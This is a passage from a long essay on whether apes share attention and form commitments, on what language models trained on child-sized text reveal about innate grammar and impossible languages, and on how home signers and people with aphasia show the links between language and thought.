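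The evidence on how apes respond when a partner stops cooperating is mixed too. Warneken's three chimpanzees never tried to bring the adult human back, but Tomasello reports that bonobos in other studies prodded humans who stopped playing, though they did not do this with other bonobos. In *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, Melis and Rossano (2022) describe an old experiment in which two chimpanzees reached out to reluctant partners, or grabbed them by the shoulder, to make them help pull a heavy box of food. They also describe an adult male who got tired of waiting for an infant to work her half of an apparatus, caught her and brought her to it. He kept nearly all the fruit. His behaviour fits the idea that apes treat partners as social tools, and the chimpanzees with the box may have seen their partners the same way.

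### A daughter shows her mother a leaf

Tomasello and Wouter Wolf used videos to test apes for joint attention. Watching the same video with a partner made apes stay closer to that partner afterwards than watching different videos did. In a second experiment, a human looked at the participant either just as the video began or later, when it was off. Children stayed closer to the person who had looked at them as the video began, but apes did not. This second result supports Tomasello's view, though a look from a human may not mean as much to an ape as it does to a child.

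Infants also hold things up just to show them to someone. In *Declarative referential gesturing in a wild chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes)*, Wilke, Lahiff and colleagues (2022) report a possible case in the wild. They filmed a chimpanzee holding out a leaf to her mother, apparently to show it to her rather than to ask for anything.

If this interpretation is right, we can no longer say that wild chimpanzees never show things to one another. One case can't establish much more than that. We can't tell from the film what the daughter wanted, and anyone who watches chimpanzees for thousands of hours will eventually see some movement that looks like showing. We also can't infer from one case what is typical. Human infants show and point to things so often that, even if this chimpanzee did exactly what they do, the two species could still differ greatly in how much they want to share attention. The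 case matters most for the claim that this motive is all-or-none, because a motive that appears only once in a lifetime can exist in a weak form.

*The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, by David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins, mentions older reports of Matata, a bonobo who sometimes pointed towards distant noises while walking in the woods, and of a free-ranging bonobo who seemed to point to inform others. Most of the examples come from apes that people raised at home or trained in language. Some of these apes were answering questions such as "Where is your nose?" rather than spontaneously drawing attention to something interesting.

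### Who should stand for each species?

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins think these reports expose a flaw in the usual comparison between apes and children. Most of the apes in experiments live in institutions, while most of the children live at home with adults who point things out to them, name objects and respond to their gestures. The two groups differ in upbringing as well as species, so a difference in pointing could come from either. Testing conditions also differ, since apes often sit behind mesh and face a member of another species, whereas children face a human and may have a parent beside them. To isolate the effect of species, researchers would have to compare apes and children with similar experience.

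In their critical review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory*, Sauciuc and Persson (2023) add that one group of children cannot represent all humans. They cite a study of how infants in three human and three chimpanzee settings engaged with a partner over an object or event. Engagement varied widely within each species, and the two ranges overlapped. Smiling during these episodes, which some researchers treat as a sign of sharing, was not common in every human group. In another study, adults watching mothers and infants from their own culture could not reliably tell looks meant to share interest from looks meant to request something, so researchers who count such looks in apes are unlikely to be more reliable.

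The review concludes that the abilities behind human cooperation evolved gradually, but it does not claim that apes cooperate as well as people. Tomasello could answer that the six-setting study used a looser definition of joint attention than his. An infant and a chimpanzee may both look from an object to a partner, but only the infant may know that the partner is sharing the experience. Sauciuc and Persson would reply that his stricter definition is based on Western children and may not describe humans in general.

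Upbringing probably does not explain everything. Melis and colleagues cite a study led by Hopkins, one of the three critics, in which rearing history had no effect on how well 138 chimpanzees followed human cues to food. Tomasello and Carpenter watched three human-raised chimpanzees and never saw them hold up an object or point just to share interest. Three animals are too few to settle the question, and even apes raised by humans do not grow up just as children do. Still, if upbringing were the main cause, we would expect these apes to do at least some of what infants do.

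### Can "not in the same way" be tested?

Tomasello says that apes do not share attention or form commitments "in the same way as young human children". Almost no result could refute this claim as worded, because an ape's success can always count as a different way of succeeding. The criteria have also become stricter. Researchers once counted looking back and forth between an object and a partner as joint attention, in infants or apes, but Tomasello now considers this very weak evidence. A stricter standard is reasonable if the old one could not distinguish between explanations and children have to meet the new one too. *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* notes that children recognise joint commitments only from about the age of three. An ape that fails a test of obligation might therefore be no different from a two-year-old.

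However, Tomasello lists the signs he would count as evidence of commitment: continuing until both partners reach the goal, protesting when the other quits, asking permission or taking leave before quitting, and showing guilt afterwards. He admits that some of these will be hard to see in animals without language. But researchers can tell whether an ape continues until both partners reach the goal, or asks permission or takes leave before quitting, just by watching it, so these two signs could be the basis of a decisive test.

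In one possible experiment, two apes that get on well would work an apparatus that feeds one partner first and the other only if both keep going. Before each round, the apes would be separated by a clear or opaque panel. The clear panel would let them exchange looks and gestures and start together, while with the opaque panel, one would start and the other would join in. In the opaque condition, they would see each other for the same length of time at another point in the round, so that seeing each other could not by itself explain a difference. The experimenters would then compare how often the ape that ate first stayed to finish, and whether it signalled to its partner before leaving.

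If apes just like company, or like this particular partner, how a round began should not affect whether they stay. If starting together commits them, they should stay more often after a mutual start, even though they have nothing more to gain. Children aged two to five from several cultures and apes with different upbringings would take the same test, and the researchers would publish their scoring rules in advance. If apes stayed more often after a mutual start, Tomasello would have to give up the claim that only humans form joint commitments, though he could still say that human commitments are stronger. If children in every culture passed by age five and apes of every upbringing failed, rearing would no longer be a good explanation for the difference.

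## What language models show about whether syntax needs an innate grammar

Tomasello and Heyes both hold that children learn grammar from the speech around them. They can be right only if that speech contains enough evidence and a child can use it without inborn knowledge of grammar. Language models are a more direct test of this than experiments on apes, which don't help much because an ape can fail to learn grammar for many reasons. Nobody writes rules of grammar into the models, so researchers can measure how much grammar they learn and from how many words.

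### The argument from poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's classic example is the English yes/no question. "The girl is tired" becomes "Is the girl tired?", and at least two rules would produce this change:

- Linear rule: move the first "is" to the front.
- Structural rule: move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

The rules give different results for "The girl who is singing is tired". The linear rule produces "Is the girl who singing is tired?", while the structural rule produces "Is the girl who is singing tired?" Only more complicated sentences like this one show which rule English follows.

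Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the argument in five steps. For this example, the steps are:

1. A child has to find the right rule among several possible ones.
2. Nearly everything she hears fits the linear rule as well as the structural one, and nobody explains to her which questions would be wrong.
3. Children still end up with the structural rule.
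4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could reliably choose it from such evidence.
5. Children must therefore have an inborn bias, specific to language, that leads them to it.

The evidence in step 2 exists but is rare. Julie Legate and Charles Yang had earlier found that decisive sentences made up less than 0.1 per cent of speech to children, and the 2026 study found 0.22 per cent in its mixture of speech and writing. At the higher rate, a child who heard a million sentences would hear about 2,200 decisive ones. Step 3 also takes time. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged from about three to four and a half formed such questions correctly 38 per cent of the time, and older children, up to nearly six, did so 80 per cent of the time.

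Language models can test step 4. If a network with no built-in grammar learns the structural rule after training on what a child hears, the step is false for that rule. A failure would be less conclusive, since some other general-purpose learner might succeed. Networks, like all learners, need some inductive bias to generalize beyond their examples. But step 4 is about biases specific to language, and the networks in today's language models can learn many other things too.

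### Training on a child's share of words

Commercial models learn from thousands of times more text than any child hears, so their fluency does not test the argument that children need an innate grammar. Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from 6 to 60 million. Yang and colleagues built collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words to match. About three-quarters of each was transcribed speech, including talk to children, conversations and film subtitles. The rest was simple writing, including stories generated by a larger language model.

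The researchers then removed sentences that fit the correct rule but not its rival, which are the direct evidence for the correct rule. A model trained on the filtered text would have to work out the rule from other kinds of sentence. They also used a collection of 100 million words, which they left unfiltered because it represents more language than a young child hears.

The team tested four rules that linguists have often used to make the argument:

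| Rule | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | What did Ruth who helped the girl like? | What did Ruth who helped like the girl? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

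Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot ask about. We can turn "Ruth, who helped the girl, likes cake" into "What does Ruth, who helped the girl, like?" but not into "Who does Ruth, who helped, like cake?" Binding rules require "himself" to refer to someone in its own clause. "Want to" can shrink to "wanna" unless the question is about the person who would act, as in "Who do you want to laugh?"

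To score a model, the team compared its perplexity on the two sentences. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If it gives the *n* words of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4, the same as if each word were one of four equally likely options. The model got a pair right if the acceptable sentence had the lower perplexity, so guessing would score 50 per cent. There were 500 pairs for each of nine sentence types.

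The main models were transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. For comparison, the team trained a much simpler program that predicts each word from the four before it and has no means of representing phrases. The percentages correct were:

| Rule | Transformer, 10m words | Transformer, 30m | Transformer, 50m | Transformer, 100m (unfiltered) | Simple program, 50m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
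| Question formation | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 61.4 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 43.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 74.6 |
| Average | 63.6 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn something about all four rules from 10 million words without direct evidence. This is less impressive than the averages suggest, because the simple program scored 74.6 per cent on "wanna", so a model can answer most of those items correctly by learning which words tend to occur near "wanna". Islands and binding are better evidence against step 4, because at 50 million words the transformers did clearly better than a program that cannot represent phrases.

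The transformers did worst on the textbook example of question formation. They scored slightly above 50 per cent after training on 10 million words and did not improve with more text. At 100 million words, the researchers could not distinguish the transformers' scores from guessing. The simple program did slightly better than the transformers, so their small early advantage over guessing is not evidence that they had learned the structural rule. A version of the same network trained on 40 gigabytes of text, more than any child hears, scored 78.7 per cent.

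Questions were difficult for the models in somewhat the same order as for children. The models did better on questions containing a clause like "who did read the book" than on those containing one like "who the boy did see", which children also understand later and less reliably.

Putting the direct evidence back at its natural rate made no consistent difference. At 50 million words, the average was 66.9 per cent with it and 69.0 without. The transformers must have learned whatever they did about islands and binding mostly from other sentences. For instance, "the girls in the red coat are tired" shows that a verb can depend on a noun several words away. But Yang and colleagues did not identify which sentences mattered, and they acknowledge that some of those they counted as indirect evidence may have been important.

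Networks can learn the structural rule for questions under other conditions. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes older networks that were trained to turn statements into questions and learned the linear rule. Other researchers used the same data but gave their networks a more realistic training goal, and those networks learned the structural rule. But Yang and colleagues point out that most successes of this sort rely on artificial sentences. Step 4 therefore looks doubtful for islands and binding, but nobody has yet shown that a network can learn the structural rule for questions from the amount of ordinary speech a child hears.

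### Building in a bias

If children have an inborn bias towards structure, giving a network a similar bias should help it. Yang and colleagues tried three on small transformers, each with 10 million words of filtered text:

- They trained the network on strings of matching brackets before it read any English, to give it a weak preference for nesting.
- They pushed it to connect words according to the grammatical structure that a parsing program had assigned to each sentence.
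- They made it concentrate on nearby words at first and gradually widened its view, following a proposal that children learn grammar well *because* their working memory is limited.

On broad tests of English grammar, the grammatical structures raised scores most, and the gradually widening view also helped. On the four rules, the benefits were smaller and uneven. The structures helped with questions and binding, while brackets combined with the widening view helped with islands.

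This counts somewhat against the idea that one inborn preference for hierarchy would be enough to learn all of these rules. The evidence is not strong, because the researchers tried only one version of each bias and one small amount of text, and a preference in a child's brain might work quite differently from the biases they tested.

### Are children better learners?

Children seem to need fewer words than the transformers. In one study, children were right about binding 57.5 per cent of the time at about age four and 89.4 per cent at about age six. The transformers reached 73 per cent after 100 million words, which is more than most children have heard by that age. On one type of island, children improved from 55.3 to 92.5 per cent between the ages of about three and five.

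The percentages are not directly comparable. Children had to act out a sentence or produce one, whereas a model only had to assign a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair. A child who forms 38 per cent of questions correctly may show more grammatical knowledge than a model that scores 50 per cent, because guessing between two sentences is right half the time, but there are too many ways to get a question wrong for guessing to produce a correct one. The difference in tests probably understates the children's ability, so it does not account for their advantage.

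An innate grammar would explain why children learn from less language than models do. But children also have information that the models lack. A child who hears "Is the girl who is singing tired?" may be able to see the girl, and knows that someone wants to find out how she feels. On Tomasello's account, children could not learn language without this understanding. Yang and colleagues review an earlier study in which training on meaning as well as form improved networks' handling of questions. Sight alone probably doesn't explain why children need less language, since blind children also learn to talk.

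### Does structure carry over to a new language?

An inborn preference for structure should work in any language a child hears. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network could acquire such a preference from one language and use it in the next. They studied subject-verb agreement. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with the subject, "dogs", rather than the nearer noun, "donkey".

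The researchers trained transformers on 50 million tokens of a first language and then on 50 million of English. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. The English text contained hardly any sentences that could show whether verbs agree with the subject or with the nearest noun. Half of the models had seen plenty of such sentences in their first language and half had not. On a test of English agreement, they chose the correct verb this often:

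| First language | Without the evidence | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Even when both languages were English, the benefit was only about five percentage points. It disappeared when the researchers gave every English word a different code in each of the two training stages, so that the network could not recognise words it had already seen. The network had apparently learned something about how particular English words behave, rather than a general principle it could apply to new ones.

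Yamaguchi and colleagues say that their study has no implications for the original debate about children. But it illustrates how a network can learn a structural rule to some extent without preferring structure in general. An innate grammar is supposed to supply that general preference before a child knows any words.

### Languages that nobody speaks

No known language puts a negative after the third word of a sentence or forms questions by saying the words backwards. Linguists call an invented language with rules like these an impossible language, because they think an inborn grammar prevents children from learning it in the normal way. In a 2023 essay in the New York Times, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages equally easily, and so cannot show how humans learn.

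Julie Kallini and her colleagues tested this claim in 2024. They trained GPT-2, a small transformer that OpenAI had released in 2019, on English and on versions of English that they had altered. The changes included the following:

| Change | What happens to "He packs his very heavy suitcase" |
|---|---|
| Reverse the sentence | suitcase heavy very his packs He |
| Put every other word first | He his heavy packs very suitcase |
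| Shuffle at random | A different order each time, with no rule |
| Count words | He pack his very heavy suitcase S |

In the last of these, the marker S shows that a verb is singular and always comes four words after the verb. In the control version, S comes directly after the verb. GPT-2 reached a lower perplexity on ordinary English than on any of the altered versions, which suggested that GPT-2 is biased towards human languages.

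Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, objected that only two of the languages were much harder to learn than English. One consisted of random shuffles, which contain no rule to learn. The other used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so GPT-2 had to learn many word orders instead of one. They concluded that complexity, not a human-like bias, had caused the difficulty. Futrell and Mahowald, who were on Kallini's team, answered that every impossible language had been harder than English. Both claims can be true if most of the languages were only a little harder.

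Reversing a sentence destroys no information because the original order can be recovered. A perfect predictor with unlimited text would therefore have the same perplexity on both versions. If a real model does worse on the reversed version, the cause must be how it learns or how much text it had. Random shuffling does destroy information, so even a perfect predictor would do worse on shuffled sentences. Bowers and Mitchell are therefore right that this result is not evidence about a model's biases.

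A rule based on counting is closest to what linguists mean by an impossible language. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same altered languages and found that placing the marker four words later raised GPT-2's perplexity by 32.9 per cent, while placing it four tokens later raised perplexity by only 8.1 per cent. GPT-2 splits "suitcase" into the two tokens "suit" and "case", so it can count tokens more directly than words. Much of its difficulty with the word-counting rule may therefore come from working out where words end, rather than from a human-like difficulty with counting.

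*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with the counting test, which the linguist Tim Hunter noticed. The impossible rule puts the marker far from the verb, while the possible one puts it next to the verb, so distance could explain the result. A fairer comparison would use a distant marker in both languages. The first language could put it after the verb's object, as in "He pack his very heavy old suitcase S". The second would still count four words after the verb, giving "He pack his very heavy old S suitcase". If the first rule were easier for a model at the same average distance, the model would have a bias toward phrases over counting.

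### Does the result hold beyond English?

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) extended Kallini's method to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They made six altered versions of each language and trained GPT-2 separately on every version. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but reversing whole sentences did so in only two.

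Perplexity also differed more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder for GPT-2 than every altered version of the other seven languages. If ease of learning explained which languages exist, it would be surprising for Russian to be harder to learn than so many impossible languages. Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 does not share the biases that shaped human languages.

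The count of 28 gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones, and many were tiny. Reversal is also a questionable example of an impossible grammar, since reversing a sentence keeps the words of each phrase together. Ziv and colleagues divided text into tokens differently from Kallini's team and used different training settings, and they acknowledge that these choices could affect the results. They reply, fairly, that a theory of human language should not depend on such technical details.

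Other studies have not settled the question. In a study of several languages that Xiulin Yang led before her work on child-sized data, GPT-2 usually learned the real languages better than altered ones, although its perplexity was slightly lower for altered Italian than for real Italian. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found that reversed English was the hardest version for GPT-2, whereas reversal made almost no difference to GPT-2 in the study by Jia and colleagues. They trained only one model in each condition, so chance may have affected the results. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, describe Ziv's results as more mixed than those of other studies and suggest using both successes and failures to find out which biases matter.

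Leivada and colleagues doubt that probabilities can reveal knowledge of grammar at all. They gave eight models sentences ending in "a glass of cold water" and changed the last words. The ungrammatical ending "water cold" was less predictable than the original, but so were "cold tears" and "cold laptops". Nonsensical endings like "cold laptops" were even less predictable than ungrammatical ones. A low probability therefore doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. The objection is less serious for two of Yang's three types of island pair, because both sentences in those pairs contain the same words in a different order, but it does apply to perplexity measured over whole texts.

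### Larger models

GPT-2 is small and old, so its biases might not be typical of newer models. Jia and colleagues compared it with Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network, is a common measure of its size. Compared with ordinary English, the altered languages raised perplexity by these percentages:

| Change | GPT-2, 0.1bn parameters | Llama, 1bn | Llama, 3bn | Qwen, 0.5bn | Qwen, 14bn |
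|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count words | 32.9 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Put every other word first | 30.3 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| Shuffle at random | 83.9 | 88.2 | 91.8 | 33.6 | 39.3 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, so they can master impossible languages as long as the meaning is recoverable. The random shuffles fit this interpretation, since their disadvantage grew slightly with model size within each family. But a perfect predictor would show much the same pattern, with no difference for the changes it could undo and a large one for random shuffling, so the results may simply mean that the newer models are better predictors.

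The comparison also has a serious confound. Llama and Qwen had already trained on about 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens before the researchers gave them the altered text. They had already learned English very well, so they only had to learn how each version rearranged it. Similarly, an English speaker can learn to read English backwards with some practice, but that does not show a child could learn backwards English as a first language.

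Size does not seem to be the main cause. The smallest Qwen model has one-sixth as many parameters as the larger Llama, yet the word-counting rule had little effect on it. Making Qwen 28 times larger reduced the difference only from 2.2 to 1.2 per cent. To find out what size does, researchers would have to train small and large models from scratch on the same impossible language.

### Would a human-like learner have to fail?

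Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, think it is misguided to compare language models with human language. In their view, human language depends on a recursive system that builds structured thoughts, while language models analyse the probabilities of strings of words. They add that children go through stages of using constructions that adults don't, and that models need vastly more text and energy than humans do. They see no reason to expect a model to explain how children learn if it learns impossible languages as easily as real ones.

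Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system trained on strings of words can represent more than strings of words, just as children who hear a stream of sound can represent more than sounds. Researchers have also found signs of hierarchical structure inside language models, partly by changing a model's internal states and observing the effect on its output.

Both sides cite a brain-scanning experiment, published by Mariacristina Musso and her colleagues in 2003, in which people learned real rules of Italian and invented rules of a kind thought impossible in human languages. Bolhuis and colleagues emphasise that a brain network including Broca's area, a region important for grammar, responded differently to the impossible rules, whereas Futrell and Mahowald emphasise that participants learned them about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. The two findings are consistent if people learned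 the impossible rules differently, perhaps by treating them as a puzzle.

The experiment shows that the ability to learn an impossible language does not by itself make a learner unlike a human. It does not show whether a child could acquire one as a mother tongue, and Kallini and Potts point out that testing this by raising children to hear nothing else would be deeply unethical.

Futrell and Mahowald do not rule out that children are born with biases, but they think the biases that make language learnable may be mild preferences instead of fixed limits, and that some may also be useful for other tasks. One example is a preference for connecting pieces of information that are close together. Even a mild preference, acting through the repeated learning that Arnon and colleagues describe, could explain why certain languages do not exist.

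### From models to children and apes

Step 4 of the argument concerns what a general-purpose learner can do, so it does not matter whether a model learns like a child. It even helps the argument if the model also learns impossible languages. If GPT-2 found real languages much easier than impossible ones because its design happened to contain a bias towards human grammar, a supporter of innate grammar could attribute its success with islands and binding to that bias. That explanation fails if Bowers and Mitchell are right that GPT-2 has no such bias.

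When a general-purpose learner acquires a rule from a realistic amount of speech, it undercuts the claim that learning the rule requires an innate grammar. Language models have partly done this for islands and binding, but hardly at all for questions. Even if they showed that an innate grammar is unnecessary, that would not show that children lack one. Merge could be inborn in humans even if a network can learn syntax without it, although its supporters would then need other evidence for it.

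These results also don't explain why apes do not learn grammar. Even if a general-purpose learner can acquire it, apes might fail because they remember too little, do not care what people are telling them, or lack Merge. Transformers have a memory advantage over both apes and children because, as Kallini and Potts note, they can retain long sequences of words almost perfectly. To test the information-capacity account, researchers could give networks a memory for order that fades as quickly as a bonobo's seems to, and measure how much grammar they still learned. If they learned nearly as much as before, poor memory for order would be a less convincing explanation for the apes' failure.

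The models also have an advantage that the first speakers lacked. People who already had grammar produced almost all the text the models learn from, and even the computer-generated stories in Yang's collections came from a model that had learned from people. A transformer trained only on recordings of bonobos might learn to predict their calls very well, but it could not learn English grammar from them. The experiments therefore concern how a learner might recover grammar from a community that uses it, and do not explain how such a community arose or why only humans formed one.

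## What people do with little language, and apes with some

Some deaf people in Nicaragua grow up without anyone to learn a language from. They cannot hear Spanish, their families do not know a sign language, and they live too far from a deaf community or have too little money to join one. They communicate with relatives and friends through gestures they have invented, called home signs.

Home signers have human brains and live among people who use modern technology, so they offer a way to test the power claim. If language is what makes a human mind powerful, home signers should have trouble with more than conversation. They do have something like a language. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) reports that mature home sign systems have several features of grammar, such as a grammatical subject. But the hearing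 people around a home signer only partly understand the system and never use it with one another.

### Counting without number words

Pirahã has no words for exact numbers, and Mundurukú has none above five. Speakers of these languages can match a row of objects by putting one object beside each, but they have trouble matching larger sets exactly when they cannot do this. This may be because they lack the words, or because their culture seldom requires exact numbers. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) tried to separate these explanations by testing four home signers in their twenties, who had jobs and handled money. The comparison groups were four hearing Nicaraguans who had not gone to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language.

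The experimenter laid out chips or knocked on the participant's fist, and the participant had to produce the same number of chips or knocks. The percentages correct were:

| Group | One to three items | More than three |
|---|---|---|
| Home signers | 93 | 33 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 100 | 91 |
| Users of American Sign Language | 100 | 94 |

The home signers' answers clustered around the right number, so they were estimating. When the chips stayed in view, they matched their fingers to the chips, and so got 61 per cent of the larger sets right and missed the others by only one or two. None of them thought to use fingers to keep track of the knocks.

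The home signers did understand that a set has an exact number. In another test, the experimenter put between three and 20 objects in a box and showed the number with her fingers. She then stirred the objects, took one out or doubled them. The home signers repeated her original gesture 97 per cent of the time when the number was unchanged, and never when it had changed.

They lacked a counting routine, a memorised list of words or signs to pair with objects in a fixed order. Pirahã speakers have a full language but also lack such a list, so a full language isn't enough to provide one. Spaepen and colleagues add that tallies, written numerals or an abacus might lead people to exact numbers without a spoken list. Counting therefore looks like one of Heyes's gadgets.

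### Predicting a mistake

Gagne and Coppola also tested four home signers, aged 26 to 35. They compared them with eight hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling, and with six deaf people who had helped to create Nicaraguan Sign Language. That language began when a school in Managua brought deaf children together in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers call these first signers Cohort 1, and the children who arrived later and learned the language from them Cohort 2.

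The home signers did as well as the others at saying what the experimenter could see and how an object looked from her side. They also passed a false-photograph test, in which the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair and swapped the duck for a truck before the picture developed. Everyone knew the picture would show the duck.

The false-belief test required very little language:

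1. The participant saw plates with one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four, and discovered that those four were fake.
2. A newcomer arrived who had not seen any of this.
3. The participant predicted which plate the newcomer would call the best, and earned a small payment for being right.

A second version used a matchbox with a key inside. The participant had to predict whether the newcomer would match it with something to light, such as a candle, or with a lock. The numbers who passed were:

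| Group | Fake cookies | Matchbox |
|---|---|---|
| Home signers | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Cohort 1 signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The home signers all predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies, as if he already knew about the fakes, so they were not guessing. But Gagne and Coppola mention a possible reason that has little to do with understanding beliefs. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they have missed, so they may come to expect hearing people to be well informed. The false-photograph test does not rule out this explanation, because it only requires remembering what was on the chair.

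The Spanish speakers are a bigger problem for the conclusion that language makes the difference. Half of them failed with the cookies, although they had heard a full language from birth. If passing had nothing to do with language, there would be about a 14 per cent chance that all four people who passed, out of these 12, were Spanish speakers.

Apes have looked towards the place where a mistaken person was about to search. Looking towards a place and choosing an answer probably draw on different abilities, as Heyes suggests. It would be strange to infer from the apes' looking that they understand beliefs better than adults who hold jobs and have friends.

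### A language that grew

Cohorts 1 and 2 are a better comparison because both had a community and a school. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested eight signers from the first cohort and ten from the second, and tested again two years later. In one test, described in Scientific American, pictures showed a boy putting a toy under a bed and leaving the room, and then another boy moving the toy. Participants chose a final picture, in which the first boy looked either under the bed or in the new place.

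The older signers, who used few signs for mental states, did badly on the test even though they had more years of social experience than the younger ones. That experience was evidently not enough to pass it. Over the two years, the signers whose language developed also got better at understanding false beliefs. According to The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, the older signers had learned new vocabulary from the younger ones.

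Improvement in the same people is stronger evidence than a difference between groups, though they could have learned about minds in other ways through new friendships. The gains did not extend to every test. Five of Gagne and Coppola's six Cohort 1 signers had taken the cookie and matchbox tests a decade earlier, and they did no better the second time.

Which part of language helps is also uncertain. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes research on deaf children who learned language late. Their vocabulary and their grasp of clauses like the one in "she thinks that the toy is under the bed" both predicted how well they understood false beliefs. Hauser and colleagues used the same kind of nesting to illustrate recursion, and this grammar may give children a way to keep a false belief separate from the facts. But a child who knows the word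 "think" has probably also had more conversations about thoughts, which could also explain the result.

The cohorts also differed in spatial reasoning. *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition* (Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues, 2010) compared signers who had begun to learn the language at the same age but about ten years apart. The second cohort, who had learned a more complex version, did better, and the researchers concluded that mature spatial thinking depends on learning particular kinds of spatial language. In National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*, Pyers says she expects the same to hold for speakers of any language.

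### Losing language after growing up with it

Evidence from adults with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, seems to point the other way. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases of people who have severe difficulty with both words and grammar but can still solve mathematical problems, work out causes, find their way around and understand what other people believe. One man with severe aphasia could do algebra. Another patient, whose grammar was severely impaired, did as well as healthy people on false-belief tests, including some about what one person thinks another person thinks. That patient could evidently nest one thought inside another but could not do the same with sentences.

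Brain scans of healthy people fit these cases. Certain areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, respond to word meanings and sentence structure whether a person is listening, reading, speaking or writing. They are largely inactive when people do arithmetic, reason logically, read computer code or think about someone's beliefs. One exception is looking at pictures of events, which activates these areas somewhat, though less than reading about the same events does. But people with aphasia can judge such pictures normally, so an area can be active during a task without being needed for it.

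Language can also stay largely intact in people who have difficulty reasoning. Fedorenko and colleagues cite cases among people with schizophrenia and people with brain damage.

One well-documented patient is enough to show that a skill can survive the loss of language, but not how often it does. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports a strong relationship between language and exact number skills after brain damage. Fedorenko and colleagues attribute such joint losses to damage that extends from language areas into neighbouring ones, but that explanation is less convincing here because the relationship seems to hold wherever the damage is.

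In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Jeffrey Watumull, one of Chomsky's co-authors on the essay about ChatGPT, rejects that conclusion. He argues that language creates thoughts instead of expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. A supporter of Merge could add that aphasia cuts Merge off from words without destroying it. People with aphasia could then still use Merge for algebra and for thinking about beliefs. But a Merge that works without sentences is hard to tell apart from the general capacity in the recursive-thought account.

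### Needed to learn, but not to use?

People with aphasia had used language for decades before their injuries, so they may have needed it to acquire skills that they can now use without it. The evidence from aphasia would then be compatible with the evidence from Nicaragua. For example, people with severe aphasia could still orient themselves in research cited by Fedorenko and colleagues, even though signers in Nicaragua who had learned a simpler language did worse on spatial tests.

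Fedorenko and colleagues give two answers. The first is that language and reasoning already depend on separate brain areas in young children. The evidence for this starts only at about age four, when most children have been talking for years, and the researchers acknowledge that little is known about how these areas change between six months and three years.

Their second answer is better. Some deaf children have almost no access to language for years, yet they can still learn mathematics, compare relations and build chains of cause and effect, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. This is consistent with the home signers' results on number, because a person who can learn to count when taught may still never invent counting on her own.

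Late access to language may also affect abilities that do not seem to require words. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that it affects how deaf and hard-of-hearing children represent sets of one to three objects, which even infants, monkeys and fish can represent. The adult home signers were almost always right about sets of this size, so any such effect may fade with age.

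### Nim and Kanzi

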